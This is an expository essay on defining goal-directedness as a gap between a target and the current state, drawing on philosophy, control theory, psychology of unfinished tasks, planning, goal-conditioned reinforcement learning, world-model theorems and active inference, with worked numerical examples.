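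The obvious repair is to ask what the cat *would* do, but this doesn't identify its goal. The cat would chase a mouse if one came out, but it would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, and it isn't crouching there for cream. Tugby adds a case in which the cat's owner would produce some salmon just as a mouse appeared. The cat would then forget about the mouse, though it is waiting for a mouse now.

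If we say that the cat would catch a mouse *unless something got in the way*, we can't list everything that might get in the way. And if "something in the way" just means anything that would stop the cat from catching the mouse, the claim becomes that the cat would catch it unless it didn't. Tugby compares these problems to those philosophers have had defining fragility by what would happen if someone struck a glass. He suspects that being goal-directed is a real property that we can't reduce to such conditionals, and may be a kind of power.

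The gap definition avoids the problem in another way, by putting the reference value inside the system. The cat represents a caught mouse whether or not there is a mouse in the hole, just as the dial is set to 20 whether or not the room ever gets that warm. The error is a difference between two internal states, so the mouse doesn't have to exist. The cat may also like cream, but cream isn't the target that keeps it at the hole.

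An earlier version of this reply appears in Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), which proposed that an action has a purpose when it occurs because it agrees with what the agent expects. Taylor's own account of purpose, in a later rejoinder, also relied on beliefs and desires, though he allowed that these could be tacit. For example, he thought that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold, even if the man had never considered the matter.

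Tugby doubts that the reply works for simple systems, because it is hard to see how they could literally contain representations. In a toilet tank, for example, the length and angle of the float arm set the water level at which the valve shuts. The same arm also shuts the valve, so no separate part serves as the tank's target.

A thermostat has a separate part for the target, and it passes simple versions of the two tests that psychologists use on rats. Turning the dial changes only the target, holding a lamp to the sensor changes only the reading, and the heater responds correctly to both changes. So if having a state with this role is enough to represent a target, a thermostat represents one and has a goal.

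Many people feel that this definition makes goals too easy to have. Tugby, in *Teleology*, doesn't object to that, and suggests that thermostats and snake plants are arguably goal-directed and that even the water cycle might be. But even if a thermostat has a goal, it has no information about what its actions would lead to, which a world model is supposed to include. If an electrician connects it to a cooler by mistake, the room gets colder, the error grows, and the thermostat makes the cooler work harder. An agent that could predict the effects of its actions might find another way to warm the room, but it would also need to be able to plan.

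### Doing without an inner target

Another option is to drop the requirement of an inner representation. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an "optimizing system" as one that tends to move from a wide range of configurations (the basin of attraction) towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. The system includes the whole situation, such as the builders together with the bricks and the building site. If someone takes down a wall overnight, the builders put it up again, and the site still ends up with a house.

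One of Flint's examples is a short program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with the guess x = 1 and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2), which gives 1.004 after the first step. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 2.916, and the program still arrives at about 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote an important variable.

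The basin is smaller than the essay's description of it, which includes every number the computer can store. A guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of 2. From 100, the first step overshoots to about −3,899 and later steps overshoot even further, like the heater that responded too strongly.

A ball rolling around in a valley is an optimizing system, and so is a tree, which keeps growing after someone cuts off a branch. Billiard balls aren't, because moving one ball usually changes where they all come to rest. A bottle with its cap on isn't either, because although the cap keeps the water in, nothing brings back a water molecule that gets out.

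Hardly anyone would say that the ball has the goal of being at the bottom. Flint doesn't either, since he treats goal-directed agents as only some of the optimizing systems. He also describes a property, retargetability, that separates clear cases of agents from the ball. A tiny change to the memory of a robot that moves a vase to a certain spot can make it take the vase somewhere else just as reliably, but no tiny change to a valley makes the ball roll to a different place. A tree falls in between, because to give it leaves of another shape you would have to change the DNA in all of its cells.

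Retargetability looks very much like having a separate target inside. The robot is easy to redirect because one small part of it determines where the vase ends up, and the rest of the machinery works for many destinations. So although the essay's definition of optimizing systems doesn't use representations, its distinction between a robot and a ball relies on something close to them.

Flint's definition also still has trouble with the empty mousehole, because a cat waiting at a hole with no mouse behind it isn't moving towards any state in which it has caught one. We could expand the basin of attraction to include situations with a mouse, but then we would again be asking what the cat would do if there were one. The definition is most useful when we can see a system recover from disturbances but don't know what is inside it.

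### Disturbing a system to find its goal

The engineer William Powers developed a method for finding out what an animal or a person is trying to do from how they recover from disturbances. His perceptual control theory holds that people act to control what they perceive. A driver on a windy road keeps changing the steering to maintain the same view of the car in its lane. *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989) describes a comparator that computes the difference between a reference signal and a sensory signal. Marken's *Doing Research on Purpose* presents the theory as an account of purpose in terms of a hierarchy of control loops.

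To apply the test, you guess which quantity the person is controlling, do something that should change it, and work out how much it would change if nobody opposed you. If it changes by about that much, your guess was wrong. If it changes much less, you look for the action that cancelled your effect, then check whether that action stops when the person can no longer perceive the quantity.

In a typical tracking task, a person uses a handle to keep a cursor on a mark while a computer applies a disturbance that pushes the cursor away. The cursor's position is the sum of the handle's effect and the disturbance. If the disturbance alone would have put the cursor 40 millimetres to the right of the mark, but it is only 2 millimetres to the right, the person has moved it 38 millimetres to the left.

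Suppose that, over a run, the handle's effect and the disturbance each have a standard deviation of 20 millimetres. If the two effects were unrelated, the variance of the cursor's position would be 20² + 20² = 800. If its actual standard deviation is 2 millimetres, the variance is 4, which is 200 times smaller, so the person is controlling the cursor or something closely connected with it.

With these numbers the correlation between handle and disturbance is −0.995, even though the person can't see the disturbance and can only see the cursor, which barely moves. This correlation follows arithmetically from keeping the cursor that close to the mark, so any theory that explains how people do this will give the same result. Hiding the cursor is the more informative part of the test, because if the person is correcting a perceived error, the cursor should start to drift as soon as they can't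 see it.

The check on perception also shows that the ball in the valley is not a control system. The ball rolls back when pushed, but gravity already predicts that, and the ball has no sense to block. In a heated room, the test can show exactly what the heater controls. A lamp beside the sensor warms it, so the heater runs less and the room gets colder, while the temperature at the sensor stays at 20 degrees. The heater therefore controls the temperature at the sensor.

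The test works less well on Scheffler's cat. If we push the cat away from the hole and it comes back, we learn that it is keeping itself near the hole, but not why. On Powers's theory, the reason is in a higher loop, and to find that loop we would have to disturb something else, perhaps by letting the cat see the mouse leave by another exit. Even after a good series of disturbances, we would still have to guess to some extent, as we do whenever we try to predict an agent's behavior from a goal we have attributed to it.

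### What happens to unfinished tasks

People also resume tasks after a disturbance, as they did when Ovsiankina interrupted them in her experiments. Lewin called the tension behind this a "quasi-need", because it makes the relevant objects attractive, as hunger does with food. He thought the same tension explained Zeigarnik's result about memory.

Ghibellini and Meier (2025), in *Interruption, recall and resumption*, combined the results of 59 publications on these two effects. Across 38 of them, people recalled 0.99 interrupted tasks for every finished one, compared with 1.90 in Zeigarnik's own work. Interrupted tasks therefore had no memory advantage in the combined results.

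Zeigarnik's method of averaging explains part of the difference. She calculated a ratio for each person and then averaged the ratios. If one person recalls 8 interrupted and 4 finished tasks, a ratio of 2, and another recalls 4 interrupted and 8 finished, a ratio of 0.5, the average ratio is 1.25, although together they recalled 12 tasks of each kind. When Ghibellini and Meier instead divided the average number of interrupted tasks recalled by the average number of finished ones, her result fell to 1.61, still far above what nearly everyone else found.

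They suggest that students in the 1920s held professors in awe and got more involved in the tasks. That is possible, but their data give it little support. If pressure to perform produced the effect, it should be strongest in experiments that presented the tasks as a test of ability, but the ratio was only 0.88 in those experiments and 1.07 in deliberately relaxed ones.

The tendency to resume tasks held up better. On average, people went back to an interrupted task 67 per cent of the time. Rates ranged across studies from 36 to 100 per cent, and the rate was 74 per cent among 875 people interrupted during an online game. Ovsiankina's own rate comes to 91 per cent, which is higher than the figure Lewin gave because it includes tasks that people only showed a tendency to resume.

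It is harder to say what 67 per cent should be compared with, but the rate at which people return to finished tasks under the same conditions would be a better comparison than the 50 per cent chance rate that Ghibellini and Meier mention. People without any tension would not necessarily pick up a half-finished puzzle half the time. Some experimenters left people alone in a room with little else to do, while others gave them new tasks and watched whether they resisted. In one experiment, people even went on with puzzles they had already completed, which a gap between the puzzle and its solution cannot explain.

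In a few of the older studies, people were less likely to resume a task when the alternative resembled it, so their target may have been broader than finishing that particular puzzle. They also resumed less often when they had known beforehand that they would be paid. The researchers explained this as a change of aim from solving the puzzle to taking part, which the participants had already done.

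In one study, some patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which causes severe amnesia, went back to a puzzle they couldn't remember starting. They had twenty minutes to fill, and the experimenter's manner may have given them a hint, so this is weak evidence. But it suggests how people could resume a task without remembering it. A person can see what is missing from a half-finished puzzle on the table, and a feedback loop that responds to this error needs no memory of the interruption.

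So the evidence supports the error signal better than it supports Lewin's tension. Feedback control predicts that people will act on a gap when they notice it and have the chance. Lewin also claimed that they would remember the gap especially well, which feedback control doesn't predict, and that claim failed.

### Gaps that people open themselves

The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier used the feedback loop as a general model of how people regulate their behaviour. In their model, people compare their perceived behaviour with a standard and act to reduce any difference. The model also includes loops in which people act to increase their distance from something they want to avoid, such as becoming someone they dislike.

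*Goal Theory vs. Control Theory*, a critical essay, compares a person with a thermostat part by part. The setting corresponds to the person's goal, the thermometer to perception and the comparator to judgement. The human side of the diagram also includes a *desire* to reduce the discrepancy. If that desire were a further goal, the model would explain one goal by assuming another. A loop theorist should say that the desire is just the way the system works, since a heater doesn't need a second setting to make it respond to the first.

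In *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003), Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke raise a different objection. They argue that people first create discrepancies by taking on challenges and then reduce them by meeting those challenges. A thermostat acts only to keep its error at zero, and a theory that includes only error reduction leaves out the first step. For example, a runner who has just covered 10 kilometres in 50 minutes, exactly as planned, may decide to aim for 48 next time. If she only wanted to have no gap, she could have kept the old target.

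People do behave like the runner. In *Prevalence and prediction of positive discrepancy creation*, participants worked on four kinds of intellectual task over several trials and chose how many problems to do. Setting goals above past performance was not uncommon, even after a lot of practice. The researchers sensibly distinguished goal-driven from performance-driven cases, since a large gap between a past score and the next goal can come from an ambitious goal or a poor score, and only an ambitious goal clearly fits Bandura and Locke's description.

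The usual reply is that a higher loop sets the reference value of the lower one. Suppose the runner wants to qualify for a race that requires a time of 45 minutes. When she runs 50 minutes, the higher loop has an error of 5 minutes and changes the target for her next run, just as the heater responds to cold by adding heat. If each new target removes 40 per cent of the remaining error, she will aim for 48 minutes, and after running 48 she will aim for 46.8. Each new target opens a gap in the lower loop as a way of closing the gap in the higher one.

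This explains the runner's targets, but it could explain almost any others, because whenever people raise or lower their goals, we can imagine a higher goal that required the change. To test the reply, researchers have to identify the higher goal before they see which targets people choose. The runner's model then makes definite predictions. Her targets should get faster by smaller and smaller amounts as she approaches 45 minutes, and if the organisers give her a place in the race regardless of her time, her targets should stop getting faster. Bandura and Locke would expect success to strengthen her belief in her abilities and lead her to take on something harder.

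If she carried on to 44 minutes, a loop theorist could still say that she had acquired a new ambition. That might be true, but the theorist would need separate evidence for it, such as what she had told the researchers about her plans. So researchers can test a particular model with a higher loop, but not the general claim that there is always some higher loop.

Researchers already dispute one such prediction. If confidence makes people overestimate their progress, they should perceive a smaller gap and try less hard, just as the heater runs less when a lamp warms its sensor. Bandura and Locke reply that evidence from many kinds of study shows that personal goals and self-efficacy, Bandura's term for people's belief that they can do something, improve motivation and performance. Both could be right, because confident people may do better than others in general, while the same person may still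 try less hard on a day when they feel they are nearly there. Bandura also objected that one of the experiments supporting the loop never measured the gap people perceived, which was supposed to explain the result.

The runner's target time comes from the race, and her goal of racing perhaps comes from wanting to be a serious athlete, but even a well-tested hierarchy has a reference value at the top that no loop sets. A feedback model can take that value as given and work out what follows from it, as we did with the 20 on the dial. Explaining where the value came from requires another theory, such as one of learning or evolution.

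## The gap as distance to a goal state in planning and learning

A heater has only one way to close its gap, but a robot that can walk, turn and pick things up has to work out which of these actions would bring it closer to its target.

In 1959 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon presented the General Problem Solver, a computer program for such problems. In its main method, means-ends analysis, the program compares the current state with the goal state and lists the differences. It picks one difference and searches for an operator (an action it can take) that reduces differences of that kind. If something prevents it from using the operator, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal, and the program applies the same method again.

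Their everyday example is a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference between the current state and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car needs a new battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by phone. So the parent first makes a phone call, which doesn't bring the child any closer to school.

Newell and his colleagues applied the program to proofs in logic, where the states are formulas and the operators are rules of inference. They gave it a table of which rules affect which differences, and a ranking of the differences by how hard they are to remove. The program worked on the hard differences first, even if this created easier ones.

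### A key at the wrong end of the corridor

Suppose the corridor robot is in cell 2 and its charger really is in cell 5. A locked door separates cells 4 and 5, and the key is in cell 1. The robot moves one cell per step, picks up the key when it enters cell 1, and can go through the door once it has the key.

If the robot measures its gap in cells, the gap is 3. It can reduce the gap to 1 by walking to cell 4, but it gets stuck there because the door blocks the way forward and walking back would increase the gap. To reach the charger, the robot has to start by walking away from it.

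| Steps taken | Cell | Has key | Cells to charger | Steps still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | no | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | yes | 0 | 0 |

The number of steps still needed falls by one each time. If the robot had walked to the door instead, this number would have risen from 5 to 7, because the robot would have had to go back three cells for the key and then four cells to the charger. In a world without chance, an agent that always moves to a state with fewer steps remaining can't get stuck.

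Means-ends analysis can handle the locked door if it ranks the differences correctly. If "the door is locked" ranks as a harder difference than "the charger is three cells away", the robot fetches the key first. With the opposite ranking, a robot that acted on each idea immediately would walk to the door, go back for the key and take nine steps instead of five. In the General Problem Solver, the programmers supplied the ranking, so they also supplied part of the knowledge of what leads to what.

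Measuring the gap in steps changes what "gap" means in the definition, because the number of steps remaining depends on what the robot can do as well as on where it is and where it is going. A thermostat can subtract one temperature from another without a model of what the heater does. But if the robot's wheels covered two cells per step, it would be closer to its charger even with the same current state and target. To measure the gap, the robot therefore has to use the part of its world model that represents what its actions lead to, and computing the exact distance is about as hard as solving the problem.

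### Searching and steering

An agent can find a good route by trying out several in its world model before walking any of them. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* calls this kind of optimisation selection and contrasts it with control. A selection process can try an option, find out how good it is and then try another, and only its final choice matters. A controller gets one attempt, like Demski's example of a heat-seeking missile, which follows a single path and can't take back a wrong turn. The essay *Control vs Selection* gives a matching example of selection, in which you look for the target with a device that can teleport you to any point in space and back.

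A chess program does both. It plays its actual game one move at a time, but before each move it searches through many possible continuations. Demski notes that, because this search takes place in a model, we can judge such an agent by how well it chooses among the options in its model or by how things turn out in the world. The robot that walked to cell 5 after someone had moved its charger did well by the first standard and badly by the second.

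Searching ahead and knowing the distance to the goal can partly replace each other. If the robot knew the exact number of steps remaining from every state, it could steer to its charger by looking just one step ahead. If the charger were within five steps and the robot could search every route of that length, it would only need a way to recognise the charger. With two possible moves at each step, there are 32 routes of five steps but more than a quadrillion of 50 steps. Planning programs therefore often search a limited number of steps ahead and use a measure of distance to the goal to judge the states they would reach.

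Distant goals tend to need more search. *On Goal-Models* gives the example of a high school student who wants to run a major company. The student is too far from that goal to reach it by small corrections and first has to choose between plans, whereas someone who already runs the company can mostly keep it on course.

### Learning how far away a goal is

Engineers rarely know the number of remaining steps for every state, so they often have agents learn it. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy takes the current state and a description of the goal as inputs. The same robot can go to the charger, the window or cell 2, depending on which goal it receives. The goal is then a separate part of the agent that someone can change without retraining the rest.

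A simple way to make such an agent hurry is to give it a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. (Rewards for progress along the way are another matter.) If the robot needs five more steps, the best total it can get is −5. Write d(s, g) for the smallest number of steps from state s to goal g, and V(s, g) for the largest total reward the agent can collect on the way. Then

V(s, g) = −d(s, g).

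So an agent that learns to predict its best future reward also learns its distance to the goal. It can learn this distance gradually, because the distance from any state is one more than the distance from the best next state. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) describes other methods that look further ahead by adding up the costs of the next several steps and the estimated distance from the state they lead to.

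This distance can be different in the two directions. From cell 2 without the key, the robot needs one step to be in cell 1 with it. If it has no way to put the key down, no number of steps leads back. Mathematicians call such a distance a quasimetric. In the definition that Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use, a quasimetric is never negative, is zero from a state to itself, and satisfies the triangle inequality

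d(s, g) ≤ d(s, m) + d(m, g)

for any state m in between. An ordinary distance would also have to be the same from g to s as from s to g. The networks in *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) combine a symmetric distance with a second term that can change when the state and the goal swap places.

When actions have random outcomes, "the number of steps" can mean more than one thing. *Hierarchical Distance Decomposition for Minimum-Action-Distance Estimation* (2026) distinguishes the smallest number of actions that could take an agent to a state from the number it can expect to need under a particular policy. Suppose one route to the charger has five slippery cells, where each move fails half the time, and another has eight dry ones. The slippery route has the lower minimum, at five actions, but the robot would need ten on average, compared with eight on the dry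 route.

An untrained agent seldom reaches the goal it receives, so it would learn slowly from successes alone. Suppose the robot sets out for the charger and ends up at the locked door after two steps. The run failed, but it still records how to get from cell 2 to cell 4. The learning program can replace the goal in the record with "be in cell 4" and treat the run as a success. This works because, as *ChronoSRL* (2026) notes, a run that misses its intended goal still reaches other states. Zheng and colleagues treat any later state in a recorded run as a possible goal for the earlier states.

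Relabelling is useful for learning distances, but it doesn't change the robot's goal, which was always to reach the charger.

### What a better distance can do

Many recent robots plan with world models that engineers train on recordings. One network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and another predicts how the list will change if the robot takes a certain action. To judge a plan, the robot usually measures the straight-line distance between the predicted list and the list for a picture of the goal. This measure has the same weakness as counting cells to the charger.

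In *Time-to-Goal*, Yu and Ye (2026) replaced only this measure and left the world model unchanged. Using sets of three moments from recorded runs, they trained a small network, without rewards, to place the first moment closer to the second than to the third. Across four simulated tasks with 50 start-and-goal pairs each, the average success rate rose from 32.7 to 63.0 per cent. A four-legged robot in a maze improved most, from 18.0 to 58.7 per cent.

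Yu and Ye also shortened the planning horizon for one task, in which a robot arm moves a cube, so the new distance may not account for all of the improvement there. The overall result hardly changes without that task, as the average still rises from 32.9 to 62.9 per cent.

Yu and Ye also tried adding up the distance at every step of a plan rather than only towards the end. In the cube task, success fell to 4.0 per cent. They suggest that necessary early stages, such as positioning the arm and preparing to grasp the cube, may look far from the goal and so be penalised. The robot with the key shows how this could happen. If we add up the distance in cells over five steps, the successful route scores 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 10. Walking to the door and standing there scores 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6, which looks better because a lower total means less distance from the goal.

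If distance is the true number of steps remaining, the successful route still scores 10, but waiting at the door scores 6 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 = 34. In a world without chance, adding up exact step counts does no harm, because no route can reduce the count by more than one per step. So the learned distance probably misjudged the early stages of the cube task, although it was good enough to compare the ends of plans. It was also symmetric, although the true number of steps from one state to another often differs from the number back.

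In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) tested an agent that had to get from one room to another through a doorway, so a goal just behind the wall could be near in space but many steps away. They used a standard planner that samples thousands of action sequences. In the 100-step version of the task, it succeeded 13.3 per cent of the time when it used the straight-line distance to the goal and 73.0 per cent when it used a learned estimate of the remaining steps.

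With a second world model, though, the learned estimate made no real difference (49.3 per cent against 52.0). A planner that Sommer and Schilling had trained to improve its own plans reached 94.0 per cent with that same world model and the learned estimate, so a good distance estimate doesn't help much if the search uses it poorly.

They also prove that an accurate world model doesn't determine which goal is nearer. Suppose a model places the agent at (0, 0), one goal at (3, 0) and another at (0, 2), so the second goal looks nearer. If every second coordinate is doubled, including those in the model's predictions, the predictions are as accurate as before, but the second goal is now at (0, 4) and looks farther away than the first. To measure the gap, the agent therefore needs a way to measure distance as well as a world model and a target, and it has to learn this separately or get it from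 its designers.

The triangle inequality helps most when an agent has to combine short pieces of experience. Zheng and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on runs only 4 metres long, then tested it in a maze that was 50 per cent larger than the benchmark's largest and could take up to 4,000 steps to cross. Their method, which builds the triangle inequality into its distance, reached the goal 27.6 per cent of the time, while none of the seven comparison methods exceeded 0.5 per cent. Averaged over all their simulated tasks, it succeeded 36.3 per cent of the time, against 18.7 per cent for the next-best method, which picks subgoals along the way. That method did better, however, on four of the five tasks that involved handling objects from camera images.

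An agent may not need to put a number on the gap. *On Goal-Models* gives the example of an architect who wants to build a great cathedral. The architect might find it very hard to score how far a given cathedral is from the ideal, but can keep moving in whichever direction seems to lead closer. Yu and Ye's network learned in a similar way, from data that showed which of two moments came sooner but included no target number of steps.

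### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

All of these planners have a world model because someone gave them one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need one, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent can't be good at a wide range of goals without containing a model of its environment, in a particular sense of "containing".

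Their proof covers environments with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes, for example, a robot that can never put down its key. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, or choices between sequences, such as "fix the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

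A *bounded goal-conditioned agent* has a maximum goal depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less, it must satisfy

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible policy achieves the goal).

If the best policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The definition requires only competence and does not specify how the agent works internally.

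The proof is a procedure for giving such an agent goals and observing its choices. Suppose the corridor robot's wheels slip, so that when it tries to move right from cell 2 it gets to cell 3 with probability 0.7. We don't know this number and can't look inside the robot. We give it a goal that requires trying the move ten times, returning to cell 2 between tries. The robot must either start with a step to the left and succeed at most r times, or start with a step to the right and succeed more than r times. It can't influence how often it slips, so a capable robot picks the more likely alternative, and its first step shows us which one that is.

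We then ask again with different values of r. The probability of at most six successes is 0.35, so for r = 6 the robot chooses "more than six". The probability of at most seven is 0.62, so for r = 7 it chooses "at most seven". If a perfect agent switches at 7, the probability we are looking for must be between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 tries instead of ten, we could find it to within about one percentage point. We can do the same for every state, action and result to build a model of the whole environment.

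An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If p is the true probability, Richens and colleagues show that the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, this is about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and a nearly useless 0.72 for goals of depth 2. An agent that often fails can still reveal an accurate model if it does reasonably well at very long goals.

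One-step goals are an exception. If the agent must reach the goal with its next action, it only has to know which action is most likely to work. If moving right gives the robot its best chance of reaching cell 3, it will move right whether this works 30 or 90 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover the probabilities from an agent that is good only at one-step goals.

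They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none of them met the definition. The recovered models still had low errors on average, and the errors shrank as the agents got better at longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, as long as δ is below one half. An agent has to get the arithmetic right at the start, but after its first step it can pursue the goals in the proof just by moving at random, since it has unlimited time and will keep coming back to the right state. Cifuentes notes that the result might no longer hold if agents also had to be quick.

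This limits how far the theorem supports the gap definition, in which the distance is a number of steps. An agent could pass the test while wandering, with no idea how far it is from any state. Richens and colleagues also say that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Their proof is therefore good support for the claim that capable agents have a world model, but not for the claim that they compare it with a target.

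### Reaching a goal without computing a distance

Some agents seem to skip the comparison. A decision transformer is a neural network that predicts sequences of events. Engineers train it on records of behaviour, such as Atari games, then specify an outcome, such as winning, and have it predict the moves that go with that outcome. The agent plays the predicted moves. A reader of *On Goal-Models* points out in a comment that such an agent has no utility function, never updates its beliefs and may not represent how likely it is to succeed, yet it plays decently. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) describes more generally how this kind of prediction can unify a world model and a policy in a single model.

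According to the same comment, these agents don't reliably choose the action most likely to produce the outcome. Suppose the records cover 100 robots that started in cell 2 without the key. Ten went left first, and eight of them reached the charger in time. Ninety went right first, and 16 of them turned round in time to reach it. Sixteen of the 24 successful robots therefore started by going right, so a network that predicts how a successful run begins will go right two times out of three, even though going left works 80 per cent of the time and going right only 18 per cent.

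Bayes's rule explains the mistake:

P(action | state, goal) ∝ P(action | state) × P(goal | state, action).

The first factor on the right-hand side is how often the recorded robots took each action, and the second is how likely they were to reach the goal afterwards. The second factor is closely related to a distance, which Zheng and colleagues define as the negative logarithm of a similar quantity that gives more weight to reaching the goal early. We could also use the network's predictions to compare how close each action brings the robot to the charger. Specifying the charger as the outcome raises the probability of going left from 10 to 33 per cent and lowers that of going right from 90 to 67 per cent. The first probability more than triples and the second falls by about a quarter, so the charger is closer on the left.

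*Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) applies this view to agents that learn to imitate recorded behaviour for a given goal. These agents in effect use the distances implied by that behaviour, rather than estimating distances directly.

A defender of the gap definition could accept an implicit distance of this kind, but then almost anything that ends up in a certain state would have one. In the corridor without the door, we could replace the robot's planner with a table of 25 entries, one for each pair of current cell and target cell. For cell 2 and target 5, the entry is "right". The robot only looks up its next move, but anyone can get a distance from the table by following the entries and counting the steps. We could also get a distance for a ball rolling into a valley by timing how long it takes to reach the bottom.

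It seems better to accept that an agent can have a goal without computing a gap. Unlike the ball, the robot with the table can still be retargeted. So can a decision transformer, since engineers can specify a different outcome for it.

The robot with the table does worse when the corridor changes. If someone installs the locked door and leaves the key in cell 1, a robot that computes distances from its map only needs to update the map. The robot with the table will walk to the door and keep pushing against it until someone writes a new table. A trained network could resemble either robot, and its moves in a familiar corridor might not show which.

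## The gap as a divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes

Distance to the goal is easiest to define when a plan can end in only one place. Suppose the corridor robot's wheels slip, so that a plan leaves it at the charger half the time and stranded by the window the other half. The robot can't measure a single distance from the result to the charger, because the plan has two possible results, each with a probability.

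These probabilities are the robot's forecast distribution, F. An agent's forecast distribution is the set of probabilities its world model gives to future outcomes if the agent follows a certain policy. The target can also be a distribution, T, which gives more probability to outcomes the agent wants more. The gap is then how far F is from T, and the agent chooses the policy that makes this gap smallest.

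### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which engineers also use to keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself during training. Its formula is

KL(F‖T) = Σ F(x) × log(F(x) / T(x)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x and the logarithm is the natural one. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

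Say the robot's target gives 0.8 to ending up at the charger and 0.2 to ending up at the window. For the plan that leads to each place half the time, the gap is

0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223.

A plan that always ends at the window has a gap of log(1/0.2) = 1.609, so the robot chooses the first plan.

The order of F and T matters. KL(F‖T) is large when a plan makes an outcome likely that has little weight in the target. If the target gave falling down the stairs a weight of 0.0001, a 5 per cent chance of a fall would add 0.05 × log(0.05/0.0001) = 0.31 to the divergence. This is why Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, describe agents that minimise this divergence as risk-averse. If F and T were swapped, the divergence would be infinite for a plan that was certain to reach the charger, because the target gives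 the window some weight and the plan gives it none.

### Risk, ambiguity and information

Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, developed largely by Karl Friston, uses this divergence, called "risk", to represent what an agent wants. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) explains risk as "the contrast between how things are and how they should be", which is very close to the gap definition. More exactly, risk is the contrast between how the agent thinks things will be if it follows a certain plan and how they should be.

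Risk is one part of a larger quantity, expected free energy, which the agent tries to keep low. In a common version,

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity.

Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would still be about its observations if it knew the true state of the world. Da Costa and colleagues illustrate it with someone who has lost their keys at night and looks first under the streetlight, because in the dark they couldn't see whether the keys were on the ground.

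Another version of the formula favors plans that are expected to provide more information about the hidden state of the world. Torresan and colleagues also include terms for what the agent would learn about the effects of its own actions. An agent may therefore gather information before it pursues its goal. But neither the ambiguity term nor these information terms contain T, so the agent's preferences enter the formula only through the comparison with the target.

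### Four kinds of target in a small grid

Torresan and colleagues noticed that researchers had hardly studied how the choice of target affects such agents. They put simulated agents in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid, with the bottom right corner as the goal. An agent could always see which tile it was on, but had to learn where its moves led. It had four moves per episode, which makes 256 possible sequences. Six of these reach the goal, by combining two moves right and two moves down.

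A "hard" target put nearly all its weight on one tile, while a "soft" target spread the weight across tiles according to their distance from that tile. Either kind could stay the same throughout the episode or change at every step to mark out a route tile by tile. Ten agents trained with each of the four resulting targets for 200 episodes.

| Target | How often the agents reached the goal |
|---|---|
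| Hard, with a route | All ten in every episode from the eighth on |
| Soft, with a route | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 |
| Soft, no route | A sharp drop near episode 50, then at least 60 per cent of agents in most episodes |
| Hard, no route | A smaller drop near episode 50, then much the same |

Without a route, agents with soft targets did slightly better overall. They were at the goal 15 per cent of the time, compared with 14.2 per cent for agents with hard targets. These figures appear to be shares of time steps. If so, the maximum is 20 per cent, because an agent could be on the goal tile only for the last of five steps, and the agents reached the goal in about 75 and 71 per cent of episodes. With ten agents of each kind, the difference is too small to support a firm conclusion.

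Unsurprisingly, agents did better when the researchers gave them the route. The drop near episode 50 comes from how KL divergence scores uncertainty. Suppose a hard target assigns a probability of 0.92 to the goal tile and 0.01 to each of the other eight. An agent that is certain it will be on the goal tile has a gap of 0.08, and one that is certain it will be on some other tile has a gap of 4.61. An agent that has no idea where it will be, and so gives every tile a probability of one ninth, has a gap of only 1.91.

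Adding up the gaps over four moves can make an unfamiliar sequence look better than a successful one, even if it leads nowhere near the goal. If the agent has learned the successful sequence well, it predicts three steps on the wrong tiles before it reaches the goal, for a total of 3 × 4.61 + 0.08 = 13.9. For a sequence it has hardly ever tried, its forecast might be flat at every step, for a total of only 4 × 1.91 = 7.6. A target that marks out the route removes this problem, because the successful sequence then matches the target at each step and scores about 0.3.

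The agents without a route ranked some failing sequences above successful ones, but they still reached the goal most of the time because they didn't just follow the top-ranked sequence. For each move, they added up the probabilities of all the sequences in which it came next, then made the move with the highest total. All six successful sequences begin with a move right or down, so their combined probability could outweigh that of a failing sequence that ranked first.

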